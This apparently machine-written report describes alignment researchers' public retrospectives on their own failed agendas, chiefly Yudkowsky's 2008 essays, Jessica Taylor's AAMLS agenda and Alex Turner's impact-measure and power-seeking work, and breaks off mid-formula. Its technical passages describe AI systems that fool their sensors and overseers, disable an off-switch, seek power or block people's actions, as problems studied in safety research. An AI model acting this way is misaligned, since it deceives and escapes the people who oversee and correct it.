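# How alignment researchers review their own failed or changed research agendas on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

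## What an agenda retrospective is and where the practice came from

An agenda retrospective is a public post in which a researcher assesses a research agenda they worked on, including what went wrong. The practice comes from AI alignment, which is research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers publish these posts on two connected websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

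In alignment research, an agenda is a set of problems with an argument for why solving them would help make advanced AI safe. A researcher may prove every theorem they set out to prove and still decide that the agenda was a mistake, because the theorems have little bearing on the AI systems that companies build, or because solving the problems would not have helped make AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wrote some of the earliest agendas. One covered agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on idealized reasoning and decision-making. Another, from 2016, listed eight problems about machine-learning systems.

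### Two forums on one database

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, and much of it is now about AI. Registered users post essays there and argue in the comments. The Alignment Forum is narrower and hosts technical discussion among people who work on AI alignment. According to a short history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The Alignment Forum's developers announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October.

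The LessWrong team built the Alignment Forum and maintains it on the same code and database as LessWrong, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. Any post on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) explains that this arrangement is meant to let newcomers take part and learn while giving established researchers room for high-level discussion among themselves. A researcher who reviews a failed agenda on the Alignment Forum therefore publishes it to LessWrong's general readership at the same time.

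A post or comment's karma is the total of readers' votes on it. Users also earn karma from votes on what they write, and their karma affects the weight of their own votes. A normal vote counts for 1 point from a user with no karma and 2 points from a user with 1,000, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Vote Strength*. Users can also cast a "strong vote" by holding the button down. So a score of 100 might come from a hundred new users or fifty established ones, which makes it a poor measure of how many people read the post. The Alignment Forum keeps its own karma, separate from the combined score on LessWrong. LessWrong's moderators also curate a small number of posts, which they feature on the front page and e-mail to subscribers.

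### Three tests

In this report, an agenda retrospective is a post whose author worked on the agenda, judges the agenda itself, and names at least one error.

Many people on LessWrong review other people's agendas. Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019) discusses iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training capable AI systems in stages. Nathan Delisle's *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective* (2025) reviews forecasts by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Such posts can be sharper than anything the original researcher would write, but they are criticism rather than agenda retrospectives. A self-written review adds inside knowledge of why the work looked promising and what the author stopped believing, and publishing it requires some sacrifice from the author.

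The requirement that a retrospective judge the agenda excludes yearly activity reports and programme reviews. A yearly report lists what a person or organization produced, usually without assessing whether they worked on the right problems. Organizers reviewing a training programme look at admissions, mentors and what participants did afterwards, and even a very frank review may not address whether any line of research was sound.

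The condition about error is the hardest to apply. Scott Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (2018) is, judging by its title, an account of how MIRI researchers arrived at logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A history of a success can meet the other two conditions without admitting any error. Reporting that an agenda ran out of money or that the field moved on isn't enough either. A useful test comes from LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* page, which defines the forum's label for such posts. The test is whether the author could have done better by reasoning better with the information available. It separates bad judgement from bad luck, since both can end an agenda but readers can learn to avoid only the first.

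That page belongs to LessWrong's system of tags, which are labels that collect posts on a topic. The tag covers reflections on past actions, with attention to what went well, what didn't and why. A table on the page contrasts it with a sister tag, *Updated Beliefs (examples thereof)*, which covers changes in general beliefs about the world, including what the author used to think, what they think now and what caused the change. Bloom, Sotala and Ravid made the distinction more plainly in an earlier wording of *Postmortems & Retrospectives*, which put posts that describe a change of belief "without reflecting on specific actions" under Updated Beliefs. The model example for Postmortems is a post on the failure of Arbital, a start-up that built a website for explanations, and the one for Updated Beliefs is a list of six misconceptions about economics.

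Agenda retrospectives fit both categories more often than the table suggests. A researcher who gives up an agenda has usually changed a belief about the world, such as what AI systems would look like, and also has years of their own decisions to account for. This report's definition follows the Postmortems tag because a change of mind about AI in general, with no agenda behind it, is a different and much more common kind of post. Users don't separate the two tags strictly, and three posts carry both, including Christiano's *Self-driving car bets* (2023). Users also write and revise the tag definitions. LessWrong's edit log shows that a user named mike_hawke reworded the distinction between them in August 2023 and that another user edited both pages in October 2025.

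Both tag pages include the sentence "Sharing such accounts publicly is prosocial". The EA Forum has copied it into its own version of the tag, which adds that authors may say whether anyone should run a similar project again. That addition suits an agenda retrospective because readers often have to decide whether to take up a problem the author has stopped working on.

### How many such posts the tag holds

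In May 2026, LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* list held 215 posts. Seven of them, about 3 percent, look like agenda retrospectives by individuals. A post counts if its title suggests the author is looking back at their own alignment work, and if the author writes as an individual rather than for an organization.

| Date | Author | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Jessica Taylor | *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* |
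| 26 February 2019 | Charlie Steiner | *How to get value learning and reference wrong* |
| 12 March 2020 | rmoehn | *I'm leaving AI alignment – you better stay* |
| 1 July 2022 | Alex Turner | *Looking back on my alignment PhD* |
| 27 December 2022 | Jay Bailey | *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* |
| 2 January 2023 | Alex Altair | *My first year in AI alignment* |
| 21 January 2025 | James Lucassen | *Retrospective: 12 [sic] Months Since MIRI* |

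A count of seven is probably too high, because only Taylor's and Steiner's titles name a research subject. The other five name a period in the author's working life, or the end of one, and such a post can meet all three conditions or say almost nothing about an agenda. Two more posts, Garrabrant's history and Turner's *Steering Gemini with BiDPO* (2025), which reports on a technique for steering a language model, are borderline, and including both would bring the total to nine. Three others are about organizations in the field, namely the alignment company Conjecture, the education project RAISE and the failed start-up AISafety.com.

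Judging again by their titles, roughly half of the 215 posts review events, training programmes, experiments that people ran on themselves, and predictions whose deadlines had passed. Six review winter solstice celebrations, and only slightly more review anything like an alignment agenda. Four are from one man's series about his poker software business. Reviewing one's own past is evidently a general habit on LessWrong, which some alignment researchers apply to their work.

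The list is a weak measure of how often they do so, because users attach tags by hand and a post that nobody tags stays off the list. The history of the AI Alignment Forum's *Updated Beliefs (examples thereof)* tag, for example, records a user adding it to a single essay. The list omits John Wentworth's *The Plan*, which began a series in which he reviews his own progress. It also omits Christiano's review of his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Both are among the best-known posts of their kind, so the seven listed posts are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total.

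### Yudkowsky's essays of 2008

The tag also omits the practice's precursor, which is older than LessWrong. In autumn 2008, Yudkowsky wrote about the history of his own mistakes on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Twelve of these essays now form a sequence called *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* on Read the Sequences, a website that hosts his collected essays. The archive of GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative front end to LessWrong, dates *My Naturalistic Awakening* to September 25 and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* to September 30.

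Yudkowsky was reviewing his plan from the second half of the 1990s to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, and the beliefs behind it. The opening essay, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, recalls his conviction that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality", so that a clever enough machine would also be good. He had also refused to define intelligence, because he had seen others define it badly and then build the wrong thing. He considered academic AI research a dead field and doubted that there could be a mathematics of intelligence.

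In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he takes back the last two of these outright. He writes that he was wrong about the field and "even wronger" about the mathematics. But he doesn't regret everything that followed from the error. Because he expected no simple answer, he read widely in neuroanatomy, cognitive psychology and evolutionary biology, and he didn't rush to implement his first bright idea. He concludes that what a person ends up doing matters more than the clever reason for doing it, since the reason may turn out to be stupid. He also notes that if he had gone down a true dead end, readers would probably never have heard from him. The same selection effect applies to every published retrospective, which is a reason not to treat them as a representative sample of failed agendas.

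*Raised in Technophilia* describes an argument in 1997 or 1998 about molecular nanotechnology, in which other enthusiasts claimed that defending against it would be easy. Yudkowsky argued that attack would win, and in doing so he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He asked himself how he could have missed this. It was the first serious challenge to his plan, but he kept the plan, now because he thought the world needed AI quickly, before nanotechnology arrived. Perhaps the most useful observation in the series for readers of later retrospectives is that a researcher can sincerely admit a large mistake and go on doing exactly the same work.

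The plan broke down in 2002. *My Naturalistic Awakening* recounts that Yudkowsky had drafted a long chapter on the organization of general intelligence, and Emil Gilliam remarked that the AI in it seemed to stay rather close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a truly alien design would be too hard for people to build. He changed his view while trying to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any mind behind it. Until then he had known of two things that produce improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, and had thought of them as opposites. The third case led him to see that each is an optimization process, something that narrows the future to a small range of possibilities.

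On this view, an AI has a model linking possible actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes, and it will steer toward whatever the function ranks highest. Nothing in this design gives the AI good values. When he reexamined the goal system he had designed in 1997, he found a problem he had missed for six years. He concluded that the system would have wiped out the human species for no purpose and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

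*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is about what to do after a discovery like that. Yudkowsky describes two ways he could have avoided facing his mistake. He could have cried that he had almost destroyed the world, which would have flattered him, or pointed out that he had no working code and so had never come close, which would have excused him. He retracts his plan to press ahead at full speed, along with his arguments for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake, and resolves not to proceed until he knows positively that it is safe. He also writes that if you tell other people who hope to build general AI that you aren't ready to write code, "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon".

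Yudkowsky still meant to work on AI, now on the problem of "Friendly AI", his name for a system whose goals are safe for humanity. A commenter called Dynamically_Linked asked how far back he had gone in reconsidering his decisions, and whether he had compared AI again with alternatives such as enhancing human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought the new plan was also risky, because a person who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things, and will probably finish after somebody else has built the first powerful system. Yudkowsky answered that building an AI and making it Friendly were one problem, because doing the right thing is not a module that engineers add to an AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to a different claim, that the field had no place for someone still trying to understand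 the problem. He said this was theoretical AI research, which plenty of academics did.

A commenter named Cormac asked how much these gross failures had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current views. Cormac added that Yudkowsky was very open about his past failures but still wrote like someone who had never admitted one. Years later, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, made a similar point, with evidence that he had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at every stage of his career. Its author later conceded that a second version should either drop the overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

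The essays are fairly weak evidence about what happened in 1997 or 2002. Yudkowsky wrote them six years after the break, largely from memory. He admits that he can't stand to read his old writing, that he isn't sure of the order of events, and that people who were present had already corrected him once. The essays do meet the three conditions, though with less technical detail than later examples. Yudkowsky explains what the 1997 goal system would have done but very little about how it worked.

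Successors took a while to appear. In July 2012 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed on LessWrong how the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was doing against its 2011 strategic plan, but that was an organization checking its own targets. The earliest post in the table above is Taylor's from June 2017, more than a year before the Alignment Forum launched. It covers the agenda of eight problems that MIRI had announced in 2016.

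## Closing an agenda after a year: Jessica Taylor on machine-learning alignment at MIRI

On 4 May 2016 MIRI published Jessica Taylor's post *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* (MIRI, 2016). Taylor, who had joined MIRI's research team the previous August, wrote that half of the team (Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and herself) would spend most of their time on the new programme for at least a year. On 27 July *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (AAMLS) set out the full agenda (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). Ten months later, in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), Taylor explained why she had stopped.

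Taylor's post is a good model of an agenda retrospective because it is short and complete. In under 2,000 words, she covers how the agenda began, what little came of it and why, which of her beliefs changed, and who should still read the paper. She says at the start that she is speaking only for herself, not for MIRI or anyone else who worked on the agenda.

### The eight problems

Taylor's agenda assumes that advanced AI will resemble the machine learning of 2016, in which a system learns from data. MIRI's older agenda, agent foundations, makes no assumption about how engineers will build advanced AI. In a 2016 talk, which MIRI later published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor also assumed that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive fairly soon, perhaps within a couple of decades, and that it is a good idea to build such systems for limited tasks, such as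 curing cancer. She wasn't confident that all three assumptions were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve attention.

| Problem | What a solution would do |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Make a system notice when its training data don't settle how to classify a new case, and ask a person |
| Robust human imitation | Train a system to do a complex task the way a trusted person would |
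| Informed oversight | Help a person judge a system's work, for example by revealing that a novel it produced is plagiarized |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Give a system goals about the world instead of about its sensor readings |
| Conservative concepts | Stop a system that makes screwdrivers from making extremely tiny ones because they are cheaper |
| Impact measures | Penalize side effects, such as stripping nearby houses for materials to build a new one |
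| Mild optimization | Make a system stop once it has achieved its goal pretty well |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove a system's default incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources |

Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work on systems far more capable than any in 2016, with very strong guarantees, such as zero significant mistakes after a certain period. The eight problems varied widely in how close they were to a mathematical formulation. Inductive ambiguity already had a precise one, while environmental goals had little more than a sketch.

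### Inductive ambiguity identification

The paper illustrates this problem with a well-known parable. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it performs remarkably well. Researchers discover that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network has only learned to detect brightness. A better classifier would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and would ask a person before labelling one.

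One existing approach was "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh published in 2008. In her talk, Taylor described it as a game. The learner has a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every input, such as the probability that a picture shows a cat. One hypothesis, h*, is true, but the learner isn't told which. In each round it receives an input x and outputs either a probability or ⊥, which means that the case is ambiguous. If its probability differs from h*(x) by more than a small margin ε, it loses the whole game. If it outputs ⊥, it receives a label that is 1 with probability h*(x) and 0 otherwise. It has to avoid losing without outputting ⊥ too often.

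A learner can win by keeping every hypothesis that has done well so far and answering only when they all agree to within ε. In the tank example, one hypothesis might classify pictures by the type of tank and another by brightness. They agree on all the training pictures but disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner outputs ⊥ and a person provides the correct label.

The method has two serious limits. Efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. The true hypothesis also has to be in the set, and Taylor pointed out that the real universe won't be, because a hypothesis has to fit in the learner's memory. A variant of KWIK handles some cases where no hypothesis is exactly right, but the number of questions a person has to answer can then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

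Taylor tried to relax the second requirement. She supposed that the system starts with a probability distribution Q over possible labelling rules, and that Q differs from the unknown true distribution P. She then assumed that Q contains a "grain of truth", which means that for some number k and every rule f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k.

If k is 100, for example, a rule with a probability of 50 percent under P must have a probability of at least 0.5 percent under Q. The right answer's probability therefore never starts out negligible, and evidence can raise it. Taylor wanted a system that was given only Q but performed almost as well as one given P. Early results suggested that this was possible in at least some settings while avoiding catastrophic behaviour.

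Taylor continued the work with Ryan Carey, whom MIRI hired in September 2016 to assist her, and they wrote up some of it on MIRI's research forum. By June 2017 she thought it looked like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident. The most important omission in her post is that she doesn't explain which step failed. Someone who wanted to pick up the grain-of-truth approach would have to work through the original posts to find out what was wrong with it.

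### Environmental goals

A reinforcement learning system learns to take actions that bring it more reward, which it receives as a signal, just as it receives camera images. Taylor and colleagues consider a system that is supposed to put a sandwich in a room. To train it, people might point a camera at the food, weigh it on a scale and press a button whenever food is present. But the resulting data fit the goal of putting a sandwich in the room no better than the goal of producing the readings that a sandwich would produce. A capable enough system could achieve the second goal by fooling the camera, the scale and the person.

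Their sketch of a solution starts from a system that has learned a model of the world with many possible states. A person places a sandwich in the room while the system observes, which picks out one state, G, that certainly contains a sandwich. A function φ then compresses each state into a short list of numbers, and the system scores any state s by its distance from G:

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖.

The paper uses three states to show why φ is hard to choose. In state A there is a real sandwich. In state B the camera faces a printed picture, the scale holds a rock of the right weight, and the system has tricked the person into pressing the button. A and B produce the same readings at first, but moving the camera would expose the picture. If φ keeps whatever helps predict future observations, it should place A and B far apart.

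In state C the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a "delusion box", a virtual world that it programmed. Its future observations can now match those of A exactly, so φ may place C right next to A and score it as a success. Taylor and colleagues respond by considering the state one step before C, when the system could perhaps still have left the virtual world and seen that there was no sandwich. That earlier state should be far from A, so if C is close to A, φ must have jumped a long way in a single step. Forbidding such jumps would keep C near the earlier state and therefore away from A.

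The argument is ingenious, but Taylor and colleagues prove none of it. They use "plausible" or "plausibly" four times in the passage and finish by calling for more work to formalize the idea. A system might still slip into the delusion gradually, through many small steps that the rule allows.

### Half of MIRI's time

MIRI's *New paper*, published in July 2016, announced that about half of the organization's time would go to the agenda from then on. In an August strategy update (MIRI, 2016), executive director Nate Soares repeated the figure and wrote that he expected modest progress that year from Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Carey and Stuart Armstrong. In an October question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, MIRI (2016) said that half of its research team had started on the agenda and that it hoped its next few hires would work on it too.

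Taylor describes the same months differently. Around September 2016 she worked on logical induction. In November and December she thought about why Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about alignment. From January she worked on "benign induction", the problem of keeping idealized prediction methods from producing harmful subagents, and from February to April on strategy and on how groups form beliefs. (She dates the work from January onward to 2016, evidently meaning 2017.) Her dates are approximate, but they leave only about two months unaccounted for between the paper's release and the following April. She writes that she was officially the lead on AAMLS but mostly did other things. She thinks this was mostly the right choice, because the other work was probably more valuable, but she admits that it made the official story "somewhat misleading".

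MIRI was more open about the agenda's results than about how much effort went into it. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) acknowledged less progress than expected on the two areas that covered most of the agenda, and blamed the preliminary state of the work and the time researchers had spent on write-ups. But it also reported "more headway" on AAMLS. A month later, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gave the two areas scores of 1 and 2 out of 5 for 2016, against forecasts of 3 for both. It also mentioned that Taylor and two colleagues had recently been working on induction, but an attentive reader would have had to infer from these details that the agenda's lead had moved on.

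The difference mattered to people deciding whether to fund MIRI. In *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, a reviewer who had considered the turn towards machine learning a mistake found from MIRI's published research that its direction had changed less than he had thought. Donors who liked the turn would have been misled in the same way.

### Taylor's diagnosis

Taylor thinks progress was slow mainly because the problems were very difficult, which she traces to how she chose them. She had picked problems that seemed important and "plausibly solveable", without any strong intuition that she could make progress on them. She had two grounds for choosing each problem, neither of which showed what to try first: an existing approach, such as using a reward signal to specify a goal about the world, had a known flaw, and there was a vague reason to think a better one existed, such as that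 humans do something different.

She contrasts this with logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction addresses. Before MIRI's researchers found logical induction, they could have had the intuition that some method would get many of the probabilities right in the limit of unlimited time. This kind of intuition gives researchers a rough idea of the theorem they are looking for.

The AAMLS problems also lacked an agreed standard for a solution, or what Taylor calls a clear "mathematical aesthetic". For environmental goals, she isn't even sure the problem has a recognizable mathematical statement. This weakness was already visible in 2016, when Taylor and colleagues wrote that they weren't yet sure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether the idea picked out a natural category at all. By LessWrong's test for a postmortem, choosing these problems was an error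 of judgement and not just bad luck, because Taylor could have drawn the same conclusion from what she knew at the time.

But a missing standard can't be the whole explanation, because Taylor still reached a probable dead end on inductive ambiguity, a problem with precise rules for winning and losing. It is the one problem on which she reports concrete ideas, which fits her view that a clear standard makes theoretical work possible.

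Taylor strongly prefers theory to experiments. She calls this a personal bias and doesn't know whether she would recommend it to the field as a whole. This preference made her a poor match for problems without a clear mathematical standard.

Her remaining explanation is that the agenda was "going for the throat". It assumed powerful machine learning and aimed to solve the whole alignment problem, including how to specify a goal. Agent foundations researchers can study how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty without settling what people want the reasoner to do, but the problems in Taylor's agenda raised the hardest parts of alignment from the start.

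### What she changed her mind about

Taylor's first update is that researchers should choose problems they have strong intuitions are solvable. She grants that such an intuition can be wrong, but argues that even then it rests on a definite model, which a researcher can test by doing the research it implies. A vague plausibility argument is much harder to refute, so a researcher may spend a year on it and learn little.

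She also came to believe that the essential problems are philosophically as well as mathematically hard. She thinks formalizing current ideas will fail because the ideas themselves are confused. As evidence, she says that after working on these problems for a long time, she tried to picture a satisfying solution, with a specific method and a proof that it would work, and couldn't imagine what the proof's premises or conclusion would be.

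Her third change concerns agendas in general. She considers four of them, including agent foundations and AAMLS, and finds that each contains "impossible" problems, ignores large parts of AI safety, or both. She still finds agendas useful because they give newcomers something to puzzle over, and because solving one of the more tractable problems can change how a researcher sees the whole. But she expects any eventual solution to come from perspectives that nobody has yet, so she stopped organizing her own work around a fixed list.

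Taylor's last and most debatable update was to give less weight to whether outsiders can understand the research. She had seen it as an advantage that outsiders could understand the agenda, and in the May 2016 announcement she wrote that the agenda would lend itself to collaboration with machine-learning researchers. By 2017 she thought that people outside alignment were worse at telling good research from bad, so writing for them creates pressure towards worse research. Researchers may also start to confuse work that outsiders admire with good work. She still considers outside understandability weakly positive, but plans to do the research first and then work out how to explain it.

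Her premise has some support. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, wrote that it had trouble judging the technical quality of MIRI's research when it made its 2016 grant. But this difficulty also counts against her conclusion. If outsiders can't assess the work, they can't catch its mistakes, and a small group that follows its own taste has few other ways to find out that its taste is wrong.

Taylor still recommends the paper, especially to people who haven't thought much about AI safety. She advises machine-learning researchers who are new to the field to start with problems from several agendas while forming their own view of how to solve the whole problem.

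### Other explanations for the lack of progress

Taylor's argument depends heavily on the comparison with agent foundations, and that comparison is weaker than it looks. She lists eight advances across three areas, but only five are distinct, because logical induction appears in all three areas and another result appears in two. Without logical induction, the older agenda's recent record would look much less impressive.

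The history of one of those areas also undercuts her reasoning. Vingean reflection is the problem of how a system can trust the conclusions of a smarter successor. According to MIRI, there was no major advance on it between late 2012 and 2016, and the organization had planned to give it lower priority. Then logical induction solved several of its open problems. Taylor was diagnosing an agenda that had been given barely one year. Someone who reviewed Vingean reflection in 2014 or 2015 could have written much the same diagnosis, and would have been wrong within two years.

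Taylor also judges the two agendas by different standards, counting theorems for agent foundations and progress towards solving the alignment problem for AAMLS. In the October 2016 session, MIRI described logical induction as a step towards understanding good reasoning rather than a tool for aligning AI systems directly. It also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's research advisers doubted the safety relevance of all three areas on Taylor's list. If the advisers were right, agent foundations made faster progress on less important questions. Taylor concedes part of this in her remark about going for the throat, but she doesn't apply it when she compares the two agendas.

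Taylor's taste for theory may explain more of the lack of progress than she acknowledges. She writes that the problems turned out not to suit purely theoretical investigation, which is different from being very difficult. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that approached several of the same problems through experiments. The AAMLS paper also proposed an experiment on mild optimization, using games with exploitable glitches to find methods that score well without exploiting the glitches. Taylor reports no results from such experiments, so her evidence shows that a few theorists struggled to make progress on the problems through theory, but not what experimenters might have achieved.

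It is also unclear how much work the agenda received. Taylor suggests that she drifted to other topics partly because the problems were so hard. That is believable, but the drift would have slowed progress however hard the problems were. She speaks only for herself and gives no estimate of the hours she or anyone else spent. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) also says the agenda had been "less obviously tractable" than its others, but this judgement rests on the same year of part-time work.

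## Judging one's own theorems: Alex Turner on impact measures, power-seeking and shard theory

Impact measures were one of the eight problems on Taylor's 2016 list. Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, worked on them from spring 2018 until June 2022. From autumn 2019 he also developed a mathematical theory of why AI systems might seek power. Taylor had struggled to state most of her problems mathematically, but Turner did so for both of his and, by his own count, proved 281 theorems. He later doubted whether the theorems describe any AI system that people will train.

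Turner has reviewed this work at length twice. He published *Looking back on my alignment PhD* in July 2022, as he finished his doctorate. In October 2024, by then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, he wrote reflections on each of his agendas for the research page of his website. In the second review he judged one agenda more favorably and another more harshly than he had in the first, and his reasons had changed.

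### Attainable utility preservation

Turner started from the idea that it is hard to tell an AI exactly what people want, such as a properly cleaned room, but easier to identify actions that are obviously a big deal. An AI with a roughly right goal and a penalty on large effects might then do useful work without much damage.

Turner thought that impact is a change in someone's ability to get what they want, whereas earlier work had defined it as a change in the state of the world. On his view, a bomb in a city has an impact because it ruins people's lives. The same bomb in an empty desert would also change the physical world, but it would hardly count as an impact.

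Attainable utility preservation (AUP) applies this idea to the AI itself. It penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals, which the designer can generate at random. In a simplified form, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task, n is the number of other goals, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Each Qᵢ is a Q-value, which measures how well an agent can achieve a goal if it takes a given action in a given state, as Daniel Filan explains in his interview with Turner about this work on his podcast AXRP (2021).

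Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and a crate blocks the direct route. It can push the crate into a corner, where the crate will be stuck for good, or go round, which takes longer. It can also disable its off-switch before going round. The numbers below are invented and assume three other goals and λ = 1.

| Action | Task reward | Ability to achieve goals 1, 2 and 3 | Average change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
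| Do nothing | 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.733 |
| Go round | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.867 |
| Disable the off-switch, then go round | 0.9 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.300 | 0.600 |

Going around the crate scores higher, even though none of the three goals mentions crates. With λ = 0.1, the robot would push the crate, because pushing would total 0.973 and going around 0.897, so a designer who sets λ too low gets no protection.

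Disabling the off-switch reduces the robot's reward because the formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post from DeepMind's safety researchers, compares such penalties with ones that count only decreases. In the robot example, a decrease-only penalty would not apply to disabling the switch, and the robot would choose to disable it by 0.9 to 0.867.

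The other measure in that comparison is relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, and her colleagues showed that a badly designed penalty can give an agent a reason to prevent every irreversible change, including changes that people make. An agent that loses reward whenever the world departs from its starting state might stop someone from eating their lunch. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state, so the agent gains nothing by stopping a person who would have eaten the lunch anyway.

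Turner first tested AUP in tiny grid worlds, where the agent had to reach its goal without trapping a crate in a corner, or rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back to cancel out its impact. He then moved to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. He rewarded the agent for destroying red patterns and finishing the level, and left fragile green patterns in its way. Using a single auxiliary goal produced by unsupervised learning, AUP taught the agent to leave the green patterns alone, although no part of its reward referred specifically to them. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents these results as evidence on whether people can build capable agents with limited impact before fully solving alignment.

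### Turner's two verdicts on AUP

Turner judges AUP in one sentence of the 2022 post, in the list of things he is proud of. He calls the method "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI means AI with general human-level abilities), but adds that it is still cool that preserving one random objective produces cautious behaviour in complicated environments.

When a reader asked why it was pointless, Turner replied that AUP, like any scheme based on a reward function, depends on knowing how rewards during training turn into stable motives in the trained system. A designer can write down a penalty for breaking vases without knowing whether training on it will produce a system that cares about vases. He thought that anyone who understood this step could probably solve much of alignment directly and would have better things to build than a low-impact agent. He also wanted an AI that could do something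 really important for the world's safety, which an impact penalty makes harder, and he expected the penalty to make systems much less competitive.

Another commenter, who had written favourably about AUP in their own papers, disagreed. They could see real cases where adding an AUP term would make a system better aligned, and thought that failing to solve every problem "hardly makes it a pointless tool". This objection seems right, though limited in scope. Two of Turner's three reasons concern how ambitious an AI project should be, and someone who only wants a household robot to be careful could reject both. His third reason, about training, is more serious, but it applies equally to every method that relies on a reward function.

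Turner had heard doubts about the agenda for years. In 2019 he asked other researchers for their *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, and said that he wanted to understand their intuitions and wouldn't argue back in the post. He quoted a grant evaluator who, without endorsements from trusted researchers, would not have recommended funding him and would have worried about drawing attention away from more promising approaches. Around 2020, about two years before he finished his PhD, Turner wrote in a comment that he broadly agreed with the pessimism about using impact measures, but not with the pessimism about the research, because it kept producing surprising results and interesting theory. He had therefore already accepted much of his 2022 verdict, but he later changed his view of whether surprising results were a good enough reason to continue.

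In his October 2024 reflections, Turner gives another reason the work hasn't mattered. Between 2018 and 2021 he expected a longer path to AGI, through robotics and reinforcement learning in simulated games. Instead, companies built systems that learn human concepts from language. He now finds the old examples "quaint", because he can hardly imagine a robot that runs on a language model, understands that its owner wants a clean room, and still smashes the vases to finish faster. It might break a vase by accident, but that would be because it misjudged the effects of its actions, which an impact penalty wouldn't fix.

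But he is also more hopeful than in 2022. He writes that AUP may one day be useful in agents built on language models, which he would like to check in with him before they do anything drastic. A designer could add a "value head" to the model, an extra output that estimates how well the agent can achieve some goal, and use changes in that estimate to train the agent to check in. He then suggests that this training may be unnecessary, because the agent might check in if people simply asked it to.

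In 2018 Turner wanted a penalty that would keep a powerful agent safe even if its goal was slightly wrong. By 2024 he had in mind something less ambitious, a training signal for one good habit. This difference makes his two verdicts easier to reconcile than they look, although he doesn't reconcile them himself. He also doesn't return to his 2022 objection that nobody knows how rewards become stable motives, although it applies to habits too.

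### What POWER measures

During his PhD, Turner conceded in a comment that AUP would never register a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because the loss wouldn't affect what the agent could achieve. AUP would register a large gain in the agent's own power, which he cared about more, and he wanted to understand mathematically why agents would seek such gains.

Alignment researchers had long argued that most goals would give a capable AI reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, an idea they call instrumental convergence. Turner felt it ought to be provable, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021. Its setting is a Markov decision process, a simple model of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's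 action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

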